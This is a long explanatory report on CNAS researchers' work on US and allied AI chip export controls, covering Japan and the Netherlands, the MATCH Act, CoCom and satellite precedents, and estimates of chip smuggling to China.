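# CNAS researchers on allied chip controls, smuggling and Cold War precedents

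## What do the chip controls forbid, and why do CNAS authors say they need allies?

An export control requires a seller to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or know-how to certain places or users, or for certain uses. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces these rules for civilian goods and for "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military applications. In October 2022 BIS used them to cut China off from the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence (AI) and from the machines that make such chips. American firms do not make all of those machines, so how long the controls remain effective depends partly on the Dutch, Japanese and other governments.

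Several researchers who study this problem write for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Emily Kilcrease, who has directed its energy, economics and security programme and earlier worked on trade and investment in the US government, writes mainly on allies and strategy. Tim Fist and his co-authors write on smuggling, inspections and security features built into chips. Erich Grunewald has worked with Fist on smuggling but belongs to a separate organisation, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The views of CNAS researchers are their own, because CNAS takes no institutional positions, as Kilcrease (2022) noted in *Challenging China's Trade Practices*, her testimony to a congressional commission on China.

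### What the rules cover

BIS can attach a licence requirement to an item, a buyer, a use or a service. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a study by Gregory Allen and Isaac Goldston for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, explains these powers and covers rules up to January 2025. Restricted items appear on the Commerce Control List, and restricted buyers, including Huawei, appear on the Entity List. An end-use rule applies to otherwise unrestricted goods when they are intended for a particular purpose. The "US persons" rule covers what Americans do for a foreign project, even when no American product is transferred.

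Before October 2022, the United States blocked sales of advanced chips to customers openly tied to the Chinese military but allowed sales of the same chips to commercial buyers in China. Shell companies made this restriction easy to evade. The October rules required a licence to sell high-end AI chips to any customer in China. BIS also required licences for equipment and American help going to Chinese factories that make advanced chips, defined as processors ("logic" chips) at 16 nanometres or below, working memory at 18 nanometres or below, and storage chips with at least 128 layers. Officials generally review applications to sell controlled AI chips to China with "a presumption of denial", so the requirement long amounted to a ban. Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, kept selling slightly weaker models to China. BIS judged them nearly as good for training AI and widened the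 controls in October 2023.

The foreign direct product rule extends US controls to some goods made abroad, although American law does not normally govern what a Dutch or Taiwanese factory sells to China. It covers goods that are the direct product of American technology or software, or that are made with equipment that is. A processor made in Taiwan can therefore need an American licence even if it never passes through the United States. In December 2024 BIS extended the rule to certain foreign chipmaking tools containing any US-origin chip, and it counted any chip made with American machines as US-origin. Allen and Goldston conclude that effectively every chip in the world meets that definition.

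The legal reach of the United States is enormous, but its industrial position is weaker and varies across the supply chain. American firms are strong in chip design, but ASML, a Dutch company, is the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on cutting-edge chips. Japan is another major toolmaker, and Germany, South Korea and Taiwan control other chokepoints. Washington can restrict AI chips largely through its control over a few American designers. To restrict chipmaking tools, it must either get allied governments to cooperate or enforce the direct product rule against allied companies.

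### Kilcrease's case for allies

Kilcrease made her argument to the Senate Banking Committee in January 2024, in testimony that CNAS published as *U.S. Economic Security Strategy, Authorities, and Bureaucratic Capacity* (2024). She grants that a control imposed by one country alone can work in the short term, and that Washington may sometimes need to act first to get allies moving. But the effect erodes if only American firms face restrictions, because foreign firms eventually supply what American firms cannot sell, a process known as backfill. The United States is left with "lost revenue and minimal impact" on Chinese technology. Her example is satellites, where Europe did not copy the American controls and European firms helped China's programme advance.

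She had made the point more starkly a year earlier in *The Illusion of Controls* (2023), a Foreign Affairs article written with Sarah Bauerle Danzman. They predicted in the subtitle that unilateral attempts to contain China's technology ambitions "will fail". The article opens by disputing that Washington could use its place in the chip supply chain as a weapon, as it does with the dollar. They wrote that countries "cannot easily weaponize interdependence". The Biden administration largely agreed that unilateral controls would work only for a limited time. After the October rules came out, a US official told Reuters that the controls would "lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us".

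Backfill applies more directly to chipmaking tools than to AI chips, because Dutch and Japanese toolmakers already compete with American firms and could take their orders. For the best AI chips, the more likely substitute is a Chinese chip. Allied controls on finished chips do little to prevent that substitution, while allied controls on chipmaking equipment do more.

Kilcrease's 2024 testimony gives three reasons why allies don't simply join the US controls. Many share some of Washington's worry about China but differ on "how hard and fast" to reduce their economic exposure. Their governments have smaller staffs and less intelligence for enforcing controls (BIS has staffing problems too). Their laws also give them less room to impose controls.

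In January 2022, *US and EU Export Control Cooperation* (Wolf, Kilcrease and Helder, 2022) compared the two systems for American and European officials. Both had traditionally served to stop the spread of weapons and the means to make them, but the US government had considerably more authority, and more practice, in going further. Apart from catch-all powers tied to weapons of mass destruction and arms embargoes, EU members could add items of their own basically only for human rights reasons or for "public security", which expressly includes preventing terrorism. Holding back a commercial rival's chip industry does not obviously fit under public security. Kilcrease told the China commission that April that governments had used these powers in only a handful of cases. They could use them more ambitiously, she said, but that would take "a significant shift in existing practice".

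### From one new regime to three options

In that 2022 testimony, Kilcrease called a new multilateral regime the "right next step". It would run alongside the Wassenaar Arrangement and gradually make it less relevant. Wassenaar, the successor to the Cold War body CoCom, is the main forum in which governments agree lists of dual-use goods to control. Under its founding text, it will not target any state. It lists items by their technical suitability for military use, which makes it hard to cover emerging technologies whose uses nobody yet knows. It works by consensus, and Russia is a member. Kilcrease found the consensus rule tolerable in itself but objected to which countries had a vote.

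Her proposed regime would have begun with a tight group including the EU, Japan, Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. Members could aim controls at a named country, and could use them to protect their technological lead or human rights as well as to prevent arms build-ups. Common licensing or a "no undercut" policy would stop one member from approving a sale that another had refused. She also wanted to include limits on outbound investment, since capital and management expertise can build up a Chinese firm without any controlled item crossing a border.

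Kilcrease drew confidence from how quickly the EU and others imposed sweeping export controls in the weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine. The United States had applied its direct product rule to Russia but exempted countries with substantially similar controls, so they avoided American enforcement on their own soil. But she warned that China's far deeper trade ties would make this hard to repeat, and that such broad measures might be politically impossible outside a war.

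By January 2024, Kilcrease treated the new regime as one option among several. Governments could instead negotiate broader economic-security agreements covering investment screening and supply chains as well as exports, or Washington could help allies strengthen their own national powers so that it could assemble ad hoc coalitions when it needed them. Kilcrease no longer ranked these options, and said the right one would be whichever won "broad buy-in" from industrialised and emerging economies. Key partners had so far been sceptical of new formal regimes. This looks like a concession to experience, since nobody had built the new regime, while an ad hoc coalition had produced some results.

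### The test with Japan and the Netherlands

By early 2023, according to Rhodium Group's *Running on Ice*, the United States had reached an understanding with Japan and the Netherlands to restrict tools for making logic chips at roughly 14 nanometres and below. Both governments announced their plans that March. Japan required licences for 23 types of equipment under a 1949 trade law. The Dutch used Article 9 of the EU's export-control regulation, the public-security clause that had looked narrow in 2022.

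In July 2025, Kilcrease (2025) wrote in *Choking on Export Controls?* that it was a political success for the countries to agree on joint controls in peacetime, outside the standing regimes, on a problem specific to China. She credited persistent diplomacy, long technical consultations and the goodwill the Biden administration had built by working with allies on Russia. She also called the agreement "a single tactical victory in a broader strategic context". Japan and the Netherlands had never matched every American control. For instance, they had not barred their citizens from working in advanced Chinese chip factories.

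The gaps go well beyond that one, as this comparison drawn from CSIS shows.

| What the control attaches to | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed items | Yes, including China-wide rules | Yes, under Article 9 | Yes, under the 1949 law |
| Named buyers | Entity List | Only through sanctions | Only for weapons of mass destruction and certain military uses |
| Services by citizens and firms | Includes help for advanced chipmaking in China | Weapons of mass destruction only | Weapons of mass destruction only |
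| Goods made abroad | Foreign direct product rule | No real equivalent | No real equivalent |

An older Japanese case suggests how the situation in the last row can weaken export controls. In 2019 Japan began requiring individual licences to export certain chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. Japanese firms legally moved production to their South Korean subsidiaries, which defeated much of the requirement's purpose.

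Delays also weakened the controls. Japan's took effect in July 2023 and the Dutch ones in September, months after the announcement. China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, most of it from the Netherlands and Japan, up from $2.9 billion in the same two months of 2022. Some of that growth may have been ordinary expansion, but buyers had good reason to stockpile before the deadline. Some older Dutch machines were exempt from the licence requirement until September 2024, according to *It Takes More Than Two to Tango*, a July 2026 essay on the law and policy site Just Security. Chinese firms have since used such machines to make more advanced chips than the equipment could normally produce, by printing a layer in several passes.

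### Two objections

Allen and Goldston conclude from the same episode that allied governments can generally impose some controls on advanced chips and equipment outside the multilateral regimes, as Japan and the Netherlands did under existing laws. This weakens part of Kilcrease's diagnosis, because a lack of legal authority cannot fully explain why an ally fails to match US controls. Enforcement capacity and political will also matter.

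They have the stronger argument on listed items. Kilcrease was still telling the Senate in January 2024 that most partners lacked "easily available ways to impose unilateral controls", seven months after the Dutch had found one. But she had also named threat perception and capacity as obstacles, and there is a legal gap for controls on named buyers, services and foreign-made goods. This affects what Washington should ask for. An allied cabinet can decide to adopt a new list of restricted machines, but a Dutch counterpart to the Entity List or the direct product rule would probably require new legislation.

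The other objection concerns whether to deny China the chips at all. *Decoupling Wastes U.S. Leverage on China*, a 2023 Foreign Policy commentary that CNAS also carries, called the October 2022 policy a mistake. It argued that by cutting China off now, the United States was giving up long-term leverage over Chinese AI and speeding up China's drive to make its own chips. It said the United States should instead keep China dependent on American technology and hold the power to deny it in reserve. On this view, a perfect coalition of allies could make matters worse by giving Beijing an even stronger reason to build everything at home.

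That argument depends on China's willingness to stay dependent. American policy since late 2025 has offered a partial test of it.

### Washington licenses the chips

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would allow Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip one generation behind its newest, to go to approved customers in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) put this into effect on 13 January by having officials review applications for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips case by case, subject to security conditions. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reported that the chips travelled through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff. Some Republicans in Congress objected at once. The AI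 Overwatch Act would require the government to notify Congress of AI chip sales to adversaries, as it does for arms sales, according to Bloomberg's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025).

The US approved far more AI chips for sale to China than companies delivered. House committee records list more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips licensed between December 2025 and May 2026, all marked "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). A Commerce official told Congress in February that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler spoke of "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

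Beijing caused part of the delay. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came in August under case-by-case Chinese import licences. Each company's American allowance was understood to be up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. Beijing was rationing chips it could buy freely, so it does not seem eager to remain dependent on them. This counts against the leverage argument but hardly refutes it. Three years of denial had already given Beijing reason to distrust the supply, much as the *Foreign Policy* commentary had predicted.

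On 17 November 2026 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had stopped shipping US-approved AI chips to China, after $2.4 billion of sales in the latest quarter. Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, noted that Nvidia had also left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its forecast. Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The day before Kress's announcement, the Commerce Department had tightened its controls with a new rule requiring licences for advanced chips going to overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies. The rule takes effect after 90 days, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026).

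A diplomat trying to bring allies into line would find this record difficult to defend. One defense is that selling China finished chips may keep it a customer, while selling it tools helps it make its own. But Kilcrease listed a clear national-security justification among the things that won over Japan and the Netherlands, and a year of licensing controlled AI chips in exchange for a 25% tariff has probably made that justification less clear.

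### Carrots, tariffs and a deadline

In late April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the STRIDE Act, which would direct the State Department to agree on shared objectives with allies and align controls across the chip supply chain, including machines, chemicals and design software. Just Security's essay presents the bill as the start of a new regime for the chip industry, with Japan, the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan as natural members. Kilcrease wanted a similar regime in 2022, but one not limited to chips. The need has grown since then because Russia has vetoed updates to the Wassenaar lists.

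Trade deals are one way to induce allies to adopt the controls. Under a trade agreement with Washington, Taiwan gets preferential terms and access to the American market, and in return must write the foreign direct product rule into its own export-control regulations. The essay recommends similar deals with others. Tariff pressure can evidently get governments to align on paper, but it is quite different from the goodwill that Kilcrease credited for the 2023 controls. A government that signs for market access still needs the staff and the will to enforce the agreement.

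The MATCH Act, which the same committee advanced, threatens allies that don't match American restrictions on selling and servicing advanced chipmaking tools in China. They would have a fixed period to do so, 150 days according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* and 240 in the July essay, after which the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their equipment directly. The design resembles the Russian exemption of 2022, but that exemption rewarded allies that had already decided to act, as most had, while the MATCH Act would set a deadline for governments that have not. By July 2026 there was a move to write three China-focused export-control measures into the annual defence bill, as Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

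Dutch objections have grown stronger. A foreign ministry spokesperson said in November that extraterritorial measures were "unacceptable between partners". Stanciuc noted that China supplied nearly a third of ASML's revenue last year, and the company's finance chief argues that limiting sales would only push Chinese rivals to build their own tools faster. A Chinese regulation from April 2026 also lets Beijing forbid foreign companies operating in China from complying with "unjustified" foreign jurisdiction, so ASML could break one country's law by obeying another's.

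Kilcrease anticipated some of this in 2022, when she cautioned that Europeans' suspicion of China would not automatically make them agree with Washington, and that the EU could use its new instrument against economic coercion to resist American as well as Chinese pressure. The EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, voiced serious concerns about the MATCH Act on 30 November 2026. Ahead of a technology summit on 2 December, the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the act "extremely unwise", according to *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), published by the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online.

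## What do earlier export controls suggest about how long chip controls can last?

The dispute over ASML resembles arguments that the United States had with its allies for much of the Cold War. From 1949 to 1994, they restricted trade with the communist bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), the closest precedent for an allied embargo on a rival power's technology. For many of those years, large amounts of restricted goods still reached the bloc.

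### How CoCom worked

CoCom's members were the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan, with Spain and Australia joining in the 1980s. It had no treaty, only what Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno (2025), in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, describe as an informal "gentlemen's agreement". This informality suited governments that wanted to play down their discrimination against Soviet trade. Delegates met regularly in Paris to negotiate shared lists of goods to withhold from the Soviet bloc, including computers, telecoms equipment and metalworking machines. A related body, ChinCom, covered China. Listing decisions had to be unanimous, according to economist Chad Bown's *The Return of Export Controls* (2023). A member that wanted to sell a listed item had to ask for an exception and show that the item no longer mattered militarily or that the buyer was unlikely to use it militarily.

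The Wassenaar Arrangement, which followed in 1996, also keeps a common list, but each government decides which exports to license. Unlike the regimes for nuclear, missile, and chemical and biological goods, it has no rule against approving a sale that another member has refused. EUV lithography machines are on the list, for example, but the arrangement does not oblige the Netherlands to withhold them from China.

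CoCom also had broader aims. Wolf and colleagues, in the 2022 paper that Kilcrease co-wrote, write that its "strategic" controls were meant to keep weapons technology out of Soviet hands, affect the Soviet bloc's economic development and prevent commodity shortages in the West. Lind and Mastanduno put more emphasis on the members' disagreement over the economic aim. When tensions rose, as after the 1979 invasion of Afghanistan, American officials pushed to weaken the whole Soviet "war economy", while most partners agreed only to deny military technology. CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when its members had settled on a narrow list.

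Wolf and colleagues write that since CoCom ended, allies have had no formal way to align their licensing decisions on the goods that Wassenaar now lists. They also write that much of the American debate about China is implicitly about reviving the "strategic" purpose of export controls, by delaying China's technological leadership even in goods with no inherent military use. They see a "subtle throwback" to that purpose in a 2021 US-EU statement that referred to "strategic" dual-use technologies. If the EU did adopt such aims, its institutions would probably argue over who was in charge, because the European Commission controls trade policy while member states treat export controls as a matter of national security.

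The paper neither proposes nor opposes new controls, so it does not argue for reviving CoCom. CNAS authors otherwise make little use of the CoCom precedent. In her 2024 testimony, Kilcrease bases her argument for involving allies on commercial satellites, which she calls the "classic case" of a control that eroded, and does not discuss CoCom.

### What happened to American satellites

From 1976 the United States treated commercial satellites as arms and licensed their export under the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). In 1996 it moved them to the Commerce Department's looser rules. That year a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite failed at launch, and engineers from two American companies, Loral and Hughes, gave China unlicensed help in finding the cause. Their advice concerned the rocket, and officials feared it would improve Chinese missiles.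 Congress nevertheless blamed the looser satellite rules and put satellites back under ITAR from March 1999.

Europe kept its looser rules. The French company Alcatel Space began marketing "ITAR-free" satellites in 2002, and a Chinese rocket launched the first of them in April 2005. Alcatel's market share rose from around 10% in 1998 to over 20% in 2004, according to The Space Review. Martin Chorzempa (2020) wrote in *For Effective Controls, Build Coalitions*, part of a CNAS series by outside experts, that American companies' share of the commercial satellite market fell from 73% in 1995 to 25% in 2005.

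Other figures show a smaller drop. In a study with the Air Force Research Laboratory, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2007) reported that the American share of satellite manufacturing revenue fell from 63% in 1996–98 to 42% in 2002–06. Its data include government satellites, which may explain some of the difference. Companies in the study said ITAR had cost them $2.35 billion in foreign sales from 2003 to 2006. They mostly blamed slow processing, since the State Department refused fewer than 1% of applications.

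The controls probably did not cause the whole fall. John Hoffner (2020), in *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"*, points out that it coincided with the dot-com crash, which bankrupted the satellite operators Iridium and Globalstar. The industry also records a satellite's revenue in its launch year, often three or more years after the order, so much of the high American share in 1996–98 came from satellites ordered while the strict rules still applied. Europe also had its own reasons to build a space industry, including its Galileo navigation system.

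Hoffner's best evidence is that the American share had recovered to 69% by 2013, while satellites were still under ITAR. This suggests that the controls did not permanently drive customers away. They could still have caused the earlier losses, though, and Hoffner accepts that the share might have been higher without them. The Foreign Service Journal (2025), which repeats Chorzempa's figures, puts the later recovery at only about 50% and credits it to other space policies. The controls plausibly reduced American firms' sales, but nobody has shown that they caused the full 48-point drop in market share.

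The satellite case is also an imperfect match for chips because ITAR covered sales to every country. American firms therefore lost customers in allied countries who disliked the paperwork, which is a different problem from European firms supplying China. The chip controls are aimed mainly at China, although the October 2023 rules extended licence requirements to another 43 countries and could deter some buyers there in the same way.

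Europe's supply of satellites to China was less independent of the United States than it looked. A State Department investigation found that the best-selling "ITAR-free" satellite contained American parts, which suppliers had exported without the right licences. By 2013 its maker had scrapped the whole line. A foreign company trying to replace Nvidia in China would find it even harder to avoid American technology, because few chips can be made without it.

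*Decoupling in Strategic Technologies* (Tim Hwang and Emily Weinstein, 2022), which Kilcrease cites, reaches the more moderate conclusion that controls on satellites hindered rivals without stopping them. The controls worked better while suppliers were concentrated in a few places, and became less effective as the technology went from cutting-edge to ordinary. This supports Kilcrease's view that controls erode, but it also suggests that delaying rivals can be worthwhile.

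### Two nuclear comparisons

In the CNAS paper *Dual-Use Technology and U.S. Export Controls*, Hannah Kelley (2023) writes that American dominance of commercial nuclear energy in the 1970s allowed Washington to keep Taiwan and South Korea from developing their own nuclear facilities. She contrasts this with the chip supply chain, which no single country dominates in that way. The nuclear example shows that a dominant supplier can stop a buyer that depends on it. It is much weaker evidence about stopping China, since Taiwan and South Korea also relied on the United States for their defence and had strong reasons to give way.

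In *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald offer Iran and North Korea as a "direct analogy". Both countries built nuclear programmes by smuggling in dual-use goods. Fist and Grunewald expect China to organise chip smuggling on a larger scale as AI becomes a higher state priority. The comparison makes it plausible that a determined government will smuggle even when most of the world opposes its programme.

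Nuclear export controls are a poor guide to whether smuggling could defeat chip controls. A country gets much of what it wants from nuclear weapons once it has built a few, but an AI developer needs thousands or tens of thousands of chips to train a leading model. It then needs better chips to keep up, because their performance per dollar doubles roughly every two years, by Fist and Grunewald's estimate. An amount of smuggling that would defeat a nuclear embargo might therefore leave a chip embargo largely effective.

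### Why CoCom leaked

The best-known breach of CoCom began in 1981, when a Soviet importer used KGB agents and trading companies to approach Toshiba Machine, a Japanese toolmaker. Toshiba agreed to supply machines for shaping submarine propellers, and Kongsberg, a state-owned Norwegian arms maker, calibrated them. The new propellers were quieter, which made Soviet submarines much harder for NATO to track. When the story broke in 1987, members of Congress smashed Toshiba stereos with sledgehammers outside the Capitol. A Japanese court later fined the company $15,000. Bown cites an estimate of $8 billion for the cost of developing new ways to track the submarines.

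Toshiba had turned the Soviets down before, but changed its mind after learning that French firms were selling them similar equipment in violation of CoCom's rules, Lind and Mastanduno write. Kongsberg had been working with toolmakers in four other allied countries since the early 1970s to sell the Soviets potentially dangerous equipment. So backfill happened inside the coalition, despite the shared lists and allied review. A new regime of the kind Kilcrease proposed in 2022 would face the same problem unless its members policed their own companies.

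Members could also export restricted goods legally by getting an exception. During the détente of the 1970s, members including the United States asked for thousands of exceptions a year. The Nixon administration let an American company, Bryant Grinder, sell the Soviets machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably helped them improve their missile guidance.

Bown traces the allies' declining enthusiasm for export controls to their industrial recovery. In 1949 Europe and Japan depended on American aid and had little advanced technology to sell, so the control lists largely followed American interests. By the 1980s they had leading manufacturers and wanted shorter lists, while the United States wanted longer ones. They also suspected the United States of wording the lists to restrict their products and spare those of American competitors. The chip controls began in conditions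 more like those of the 1980s, with Dutch and Japanese toolmakers already among the world's best.

The United States tried to make up for weak cooperation by punishing foreign companies. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, Washington extended sanctions to European firms involved in a pipeline project with the Soviet Union, but European governments told the firms to carry out their contracts anyway. In 1988, after the Toshiba scandal, Congress authorised sanctions on foreign companies for future violations of CoCom's rules. Bown sees a flaw in this approach, because harsher penalties would make allies less willing to add new products to the list. The MATCH Act would avoid this problem by imposing American controls without an ally's consent, which makes it more like the pipeline sanctions.

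*H200: A Perspective on Export Control Failures*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis, another Washington think tank, draws a different lesson from the propeller case. It argues that the United States responded by tightening its controls on machine tools, which drove American toolmakers out of business. Bown's history makes this seem too simple, because Japanese and European manufacturers were already beating American companies, and the 1988 law also created a process for removing many controls that only the United States imposed.

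CoCom may still have delayed Soviet progress somewhat. Maurice Mountain, who ran the Pentagon's export-control work, estimated in 1978 that controls had contributed to an American lead of two to five years in electronics. The Pentagon later calculated that Soviet spying and smuggling had cut the lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later. Both estimates come from officials with an interest in strict controls, and neither separates the effect of the embargo from the weaknesses of the Soviet economy.

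### Does China absorb technology better?

Those weaknesses are central to Lind and Mastanduno's argument. The Soviet Union obtained much Western technology but struggled to use it. Learning a new process could make factory managers miss their quotas, and copying was so slow that by the time engineers had reproduced a Western plant, the West had newer technology. Chinese companies, by contrast, compete in world markets and have become very good at building on foreign technology. China now supplies about 80% of the world's solar cell exports and 80% of its lithium-ion batteries.

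Lind and Mastanduno add that most other conditions are worse than they were for CoCom. Trade with the Warsaw Pact was at most 10% of members' total trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The Netherlands and Germany face no direct military threat from China. The only condition still as favourable is that a few friendly countries hold most of the key technology.

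The CNAS researchers are convincing on the allies, but their solar example only partly supports their case about absorption. They say China built its solar industry with Australian research expertise and Californian venture capital. The example therefore shows how much China can do with open access to foreign knowledge, which the chip controls are meant to restrict. The researchers also suggest that controls may be speeding up Chinese innovation, citing Huawei's 2023 phone and the AI company DeepSeek's 2025 model. Those successes show that Chinese firms adapted, but to tell whether the controls sped them up, we would need to know how fast the same firms would have moved with unlimited access to the best chips and machines.

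### How the chip controls are eroding

An export control can weaken when foreign suppliers replace the withheld goods (backfill), when allies disagree, or when the target learns to make the product itself. Backfill mainly threatens controls on chipmaking tools rather than finished AI chips.

Disagreement among allies has mostly led to delays and exemptions. The delays gave Chinese companies time to stockpile machines. The Biden administration gave waivers to the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and the South Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix so they could keep sending restricted technology to their factories in China. These waivers resemble CoCom's exceptions, which also served to keep partners cooperating.

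China's own production is the most serious threat to the controls on AI chips, and it has depended on the other two weaknesses. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, could not buy EUV machines, so it imported more of the older deep ultraviolet machines. Lind and Mastanduno report that SMIC used these to make the 7-nanometre Ascend 910B, an AI chip designed by Huawei, and later 5-nanometre chips. By then TSMC was making 3-nanometre chips and getting far more usable chips from its production lines. Huawei has opened a research centre to develop its own lithography machines and has hired former ASML employees. A later CNAS commentary by Michelle Nie, Autumn Dorsey and Janet Egan cited a Reuters report that China had apparently built a prototype EUV machine. ASML's monopoly suggests that turning the prototype into a reliable production tool is hard, but if China succeeds, allied controls on lithography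 will lose much of their force.

Fist and Grunewald predicted in 2023 that Chinese chips would probably lag behind those of the United States and its allies "for years to come". Chinese demand for American chips in 2026 fits that forecast. Leading Chinese companies still bought Nvidia's H200, although it was no longer Nvidia's best chip, and others rented advanced American chips in overseas data centres. They would have less reason to do either if Chinese factories could make enough equally good chips.

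However, purchases measure Chinese output only indirectly, and Beijing's policy distorts them. Beijing rations imports of the H200, which guarantees Huawei and other Chinese designers customers who might otherwise have bought from Nvidia. These sales give the domestic industry money and experience even while its chips are worse. Continued low sales of American chips to China after Nvidia's November halt would therefore not be enough to show that Chinese chips have caught up.

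## How many banned chips reach China, and why has enforcement missed them?

Chinese companies that want better chips than Huawei can make can also buy smuggled American ones. Nobody knows how many they buy, because smugglers hide their sales and American officials have little power to look for the chips inside China. Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald have tried twice to quantify the trade, with a forecast in October 2023 and an estimate in June 2025. Later researchers have relied heavily on their method.

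### The forecast and the follow-up

In their 2023 CNAS paper, Fist and Grunewald guessed that hundreds of controlled AI chips, or plausibly a few thousand, would reach China that year. The trade they could see was small. Reporters had found dealers in Shenzhen selling a few chips at a time, and a video on Chinese social media showed someone with four H100s, then Nvidia's best AI chip. If China organised the larger effort they expected, they thought it might bring in thousands or tens of thousands of chips a year, and they gave a 50% chance that it would bring in more than 12,500 in 2024.

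Such an effort seems to have started within months. Gregory Allen told the House science committee in his *Written Testimony* that, according to industry sources, large-scale H100 smuggling was under way by early 2024. In mid-2024 the technology news site The Information interviewed people from eight smuggling networks, and by Allen's account each network gave evidence of H100 deals worth more than $100 million. One reported deal came to about $50,000 a chip. At that price, the eight networks would have moved at least 16,000 chips, which is already more than 12,500.

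Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. The median is eleven times the midpoint of their forecast, although their 2023 simulations had allowed for hundreds of thousands. The 2025 figure comes from a similar model, not a count, so it doesn't quite confirm the forecast. In 2023 they wrote that smugglers should ideally get no more than tens or hundreds of chips into China a year, and even the bottom of the new range is far above that.

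### How the 2025 estimate works

The 2025 figure comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates a total from uncertain inputs. The researcher gives each input a range instead of a single value. A computer picks a random value from each range, calculates the total and repeats this many times. If the ranges are sensible, the spread of the totals shows how uncertain the estimate is.

Grunewald and Fist modelled two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy fairly small numbers of chips from resellers in third countries and send them on to China. The total depends on the number of sellers in China and how many chips each one sells. The Wall Street Journal had found about 70 online sellers in July 2024 and confirmed 25 of them, so Grunewald and Fist used a range of 38 to 150 sellers, each moving between 17 and 1,000 chips a month.

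In the other route, front companies in South and Southeast Asia pose as cloud providers, which rent out computing power. They buy chips directly from server makers or chip companies and divert part of each purchase. The model has one to ten such companies, each buying 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year. Grunewald and Fist gave a 75% chance that only the shell-company route mattered in 2024, a 20% chance that both did, and a 5% chance that the whole framework was wrong.

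The estimate depends heavily on how many chips each seller moves. From press reports, the pair calculated an average of about 200 controlled chips per seller per year, which they used as the bottom of their range. At that rate, 70 sellers would smuggle only about 14,000 chips a year. To reach 140,000 through shell companies alone, the same sellers would have to average 2,000 each.

Grunewald and Fist had reasons for a higher estimate. Reporters had documented single deals for between 2,000 and 4,800 chips, and the biggest smugglers may avoid reporters. A few large dealers could easily account for most of the trade. Still, the median depends more on this judgement than on the reporters' counts. Grunewald and Fist also acknowledge that they focused on how smuggling could succeed, and so probably understated how hard it is.

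### How good is the evidence?

Grunewald and Fist write that six news outlets had independently reported large-scale smuggling. Singapore had also arrested three people suspected of diverting servers worth $390 million. The press reports are strong evidence that a large market exists, but they are less useful for estimating its size. Reporters who interview dealers in the same market may describe the same chips twice, and dealers have reasons to exaggerate their stock.

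Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips, 57 for servers (which typically hold eight chips) and 75 for single cards. Some sellers on one of the sites stated their stock, which averaged about 1,200 chips for server listings and 400 for card listings. Applying those averages to all 132 listings gives roughly 100,000 chips. But some listings are probably fake, and large buyers are unlikely to shop this way. The two researchers sensibly treat the listings mainly as evidence that the market exists.

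As further evidence of smuggling, they note that only two of 22 notable AI models developed solely in China by 2025 were trained on Chinese chips. This shows that Chinese developers prefer American chips, but many of them could get those chips legally. DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on H800s, the slightly weaker chips that Nvidia could sell to China until October 2023. Prices and delivery times are probably a better sign of large-scale smuggling. Press reports suggested that smuggled chips cost little more in China than legal ones did in the United States, and arrived within weeks. Buyers would probably have paid more and waited longer if only a few thousand chips had been getting through.

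In one passage, the two researchers write that the evidence "strongly suggests" at least 100,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. Their own model implies that this is only somewhat more likely than not, and the model's estimate is safer to quote.

If the estimate is right, smuggled chips provided about 10% of the computing power that China acquired in 2024 for training AI models (range 1% to 40%) and about 6% of what it acquired for running them (1% to 30%). The rest came from Huawei's chips and about a million H20 chips, which Nvidia designed to comply with the export rules. Smuggled chips' share is lower for running models because the H20 is well suited to that work. Grunewald and Fist assume that developers can use 80% of an H20's theoretical speed when running a model, but only 12% of an H100's.

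### Why Epoch AI's number is larger

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million "H100-equivalents" into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. That median is almost five times the 2025 CNAS estimate, but most of the difference comes from the units and the period.

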